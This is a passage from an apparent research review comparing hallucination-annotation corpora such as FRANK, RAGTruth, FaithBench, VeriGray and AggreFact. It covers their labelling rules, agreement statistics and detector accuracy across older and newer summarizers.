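**"Award-winning food"** is literally true because a dish won third prize at a street fair, though most readers will imagine a grander award. FRANK has no error type for emphasis, and under VeriGray's definitions the record supports the sentence. VeriGray's detector prompt is harder to apply, because the phrase is logically weaker than the record (it leaves out the dish, the prize and the fair) but sounds stronger. RAGTruth's "subtle conflict" includes terms with "different implications or severity", which might cover the phrase. FaithBench's closest example is the train delay of "almost 3 hours", which is labelled questionable. Only the hotel scheme has a label designed for this kind of statement.

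### Pooling the labels

The complete answer counts as hallucinated under every corpus's rules because it gives the wrong year. The results are different for a shorter answer that gets the year right and adds only the sentence about the capital or only the one about the food.

| Answer | FRANK | RAGTruth | FaithBench | VeriGray | HotelCheckSpan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five statements | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
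| Correct year, capital of Portugal | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Acceptable | Left out | Hallucinated |
| Correct year, award-winning food | Acceptable | Unclear | Unclear | Acceptable | Hallucinated |

The table counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains at least one error. For FaithBench, it follows Bao and colleagues, who count benign summaries as clean and questionable ones as hallucinated when scoring detectors. VeriGray has no labels for whole answers, so its column is based on the assumption that one unfaithful sentence makes an answer hallucinated.

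A detector that flags the answer about the capital would therefore be correct on RAGTruth and incorrect on FaithBench. VeriGray's main scores would exclude the out-dependent sentence. Setting the detector to accept common knowledge would probably raise its score on FaithBench and lower it on RAGTruth, although developers can use RAGTruth's flag to remove such spans before scoring.

Pooling also hides how much of an answer is wrong. Pagnoni and colleagues offer the alternative of averaging the sentence judgements into a score from 0 to 1. Under FRANK's rules, two of the five sentences are clearly wrong and two more are arguable, so the whole answer would score between 0.2 and 0.6.

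The number of errors also depends on the unit of annotation. Suppose the model had written, "The Crooked Ladle, which opened in 2006 in the capital of Portugal, has no parking." RAGTruth's annotators could mark three spans. In VeriGray this would be one contradicting sentence, because the wrong year determines the whole sentence's label. In FRANK it would be one wrong sentence with up to two error types.

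### Published agreement figures

The next table lists the agreement figures for the same five corpora. The hotel figures again come from the 2025 study.

| Corpus | Unit | Statistic | Had annotators conferred? | How the samples were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK, error or not | Sentence | Fleiss' kappa 0.58 | No | 250 articles from each of two news collections |
| FRANK, error type | Sentence | Fleiss' kappa 0.39 | No | Only sentences that all three workers called wrong |
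| FRANK, majority against an expert | Sentence | Cohen's kappa 0.86 | No | 201 sentences from both collections |
| RAGTruth, answers | Answer | 91.8% agreement | No | Random inputs, with questions limited to daily life |
| RAGTruth, spans | Span | 78.8% agreement, not defined further | No | Same |
| FaithBench, consistent or unwanted only | Summary | Krippendorff's alpha 0.75 | Apparently yes | Passages that divided five detectors |
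| FaithBench, with "questionable" as a third label | Summary | Krippendorff's alpha 0.58 | Apparently yes | Same |
| VeriGray | Sentence | None published | A second annotator reviewed the labels | FaithBench passages, without the shortest and the self-contradictory |
| Hotel highlights, any error type | Span | F1 0.34 (longer descriptions), 0.28 (shorter) | No | 496 highlights written by a model |
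| Hotel highlights, same error type | Span | F1 0.20 (longer), 0.11 (shorter) | No | Same |

An expert check found no error in about half of the marked spans in the hotel highlights, so those labels are probably the least reliable. Their low F1 is not evidence of this, and the results should not be read as a ranking with RAGTruth at the top and the hotel highlights at the bottom.

The same marks can give very different agreement figures depending on the unit compared. Suppose one annotator marks "2006" and "the capital of Portugal" in the invented answer, and another marks "opened in 2006" and "no parking". Both find a hallucination in the answer, so they agree 100% at the answer level. At the sentence level, they agree on three of the five sentences, or 60%, which gives a kappa of 0.17. Their marks share only the four characters of "2006", so the character-level F1 is 2 × 4 ÷ (27 + 24),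 or 0.16.

The statistics are also on different scales. FRANK's 0.58 corresponds to two workers agreeing on about 82% of sentences, which is closer to RAGTruth's 91.8% than 0.58 suggests. Part of the remaining gap could come from the corpora's different mixes of easy and hard cases.

FRANK and FaithBench both report agreement of 0.58, but FRANK's figure comes from crowd workers who judged sentences separately, and FaithBench's apparently comes from annotators who had already discussed the summaries. Discussion raises agreement, but FaithBench also uses passages chosen because detectors disagree on them, which probably lowers it. The FaithBench paper doesn't report the size of either effect, so its figure can't be adjusted for comparison with FRANK's.

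A fair comparison would need people with the same training to label the same answers independently under each set of rules. None of the five papers includes such a test. VeriGray and FaithBench share some summaries, so a team could start with those.

### AggreFact: nine corpora under one set of types

Tang and colleagues merged nine corpora into a single benchmark, AggreFact, instead of comparing them. They released it in 2022, and the final version appeared in 2023. It has about 9,300 machine-written summaries of CNN/DM and XSum articles, including those from FRANK, CLIFF, and the corpus of Maynez and colleagues.

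Depending on the corpus, the original annotators labelled summaries, sentences, spans, words or names. Tang and colleagues list kappas for six of the nine corpora in one column, ranging from 0.34 to 0.81. For FRANK, they give the 0.53 that Laban and colleagues calculated rather than the 0.58 in FRANK's own paper.

Tang and colleagues first labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent. Even this required deciding what counts as an error. The Polytope corpus had labels for unnecessary additions, omissions and repetition. An earlier merged collection had treated summaries with these faults as inconsistent, but Tang and colleagues counted them as consistent because the faults don't concern factual accuracy. They also had to settle the conflicts described earlier between FRANK and Maynez and colleagues.

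They decided against relabelling everything because several versions of each corpus with different annotators' opinions could confuse researchers. RAGTruth now has that problem. But leaving the labels alone keeps any errors that the original annotators missed.

Four of the nine corpora had labels detailed enough to sort by error type. Tang and colleagues divided errors into intrinsic and extrinsic, and each of these into errors in a noun phrase and errors in a predicate, with extra categories for sentences that were wrong throughout. Where annotators had marked spans, software checked whether the span contained a predicate. FRANK has no spans, so each of its types had to go into one category:

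| FRANK type | Common type in AggreFact |
|---|---|
| Entity, out of article | Extrinsic, noun phrase |
| Predicate, grammar | Extrinsic, predicate |
| Circumstance, coreference | Intrinsic, noun phrase |
| All others, such as discourse link | Intrinsic, predicate |

The table works for the invented restaurant's wrong year, a circumstance error that it classifies as intrinsic, and for the claim about the capital of Portugal, which it classifies as extrinsic. It works badly for FRANK's own example of a predicate error, in which a summary claims that the FDA rejected a vaccine it had approved. The table classifies this error as extrinsic even though the article contradicts the claim.

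Tang and colleagues inspected 30 inconsistent summaries from each of three corpora and report that over 90% of the conversions were right, though those from FRANK were the least accurate. They left FRANK out when they later tested which error types detectors find.

Converting errors to common types also didn't remove differences in how the corpora treat true but unsupported details. These count as extrinsic errors in the corpus of Maynez and colleagues, but Tang and colleagues ignored CLIFF's "world knowledge" label when they converted its errors. A sentence like the one about Portugal's capital would therefore be an extrinsic error if it came from the first corpus but not if it came from CLIFF.

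Perhaps as a result, the same summarizer had a different mix of errors in different corpora. For XSum articles, BART made mostly intrinsic errors according to one corpus and more extrinsic noun-phrase errors according to CLIFF. Tang and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers disagreed about the boundaries between error types.

### Older and newer summarizers

AggreFact showed more clearly how detectors' performance depends on the age of the summarizer. Tang and colleagues sorted the summarizers into three groups: the oldest systems, such as the pointer-generator; early models based on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models; and BART, PEGASUS and T5, the strongest fine-tuned summarizers at the time. The table gives balanced accuracy on CNN/DM summaries.

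| Detector | Oldest | Early Transformers | BART, PEGASUS, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| ChatGPT, rating from 1 to 5 | 71.2% | 65.8% | 55.8% |
| ChatGPT, score from 0 to 100 | 71.0% | 63.6% | 48.0% |
| DAE | 69.7% | 67.9% | 59.4% |
| ChatGPT, reasoning first | 66.7% | 60.4% | 49.7% |
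| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |

All nine detectors did worse on the newest group of summaries than on the oldest. Their average score fell from 73% to 60%, and two of the ChatGPT methods did no better than guessing. QAFactEval ranked first on the oldest group but fifth on the newest.

A single score for the whole benchmark would have hidden this, because the oldest systems wrote 73% of the CNN/DM summaries.

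The decline doesn't appear on XSum. For the eight detectors with results in all three groups, average accuracy was 58% on the oldest summaries, 63% on those from early Transformers and 60% on the newest. So AggreFact doesn't show that newer summaries are always harder to check.

The ranking also depends on how researchers set the cutoff above which a summary counts as consistent. In the table, most detectors had a separate cutoff for each corpus and group. With one cutoff for all the newest CNN/DM summaries, QuestEval came first with 70.2%, and SummaC-Conv dropped from 70.3% to 61.0%. Changing the cutoff can't be the only cause of these changes, because ChatGPT's yes-or-no method, which has no cutoff, also fell from 66.2% to 56.3%. The two sets of scores may also combine the corpora differently.

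Results for individual error types also varied between the two news collections. Among summaries whose only error was an extrinsic noun phrase, QuestEval caught 72% in CNN/DM and 41% in XSum, while ChatGPT's yes-or-no method caught 63% in CNN/DM and 74% in XSum. These figures measure only recall, so a detector can score higher by flagging more summaries. Still, they suggest that errors with the same label can differ quite a bit in how hard they are to detect.
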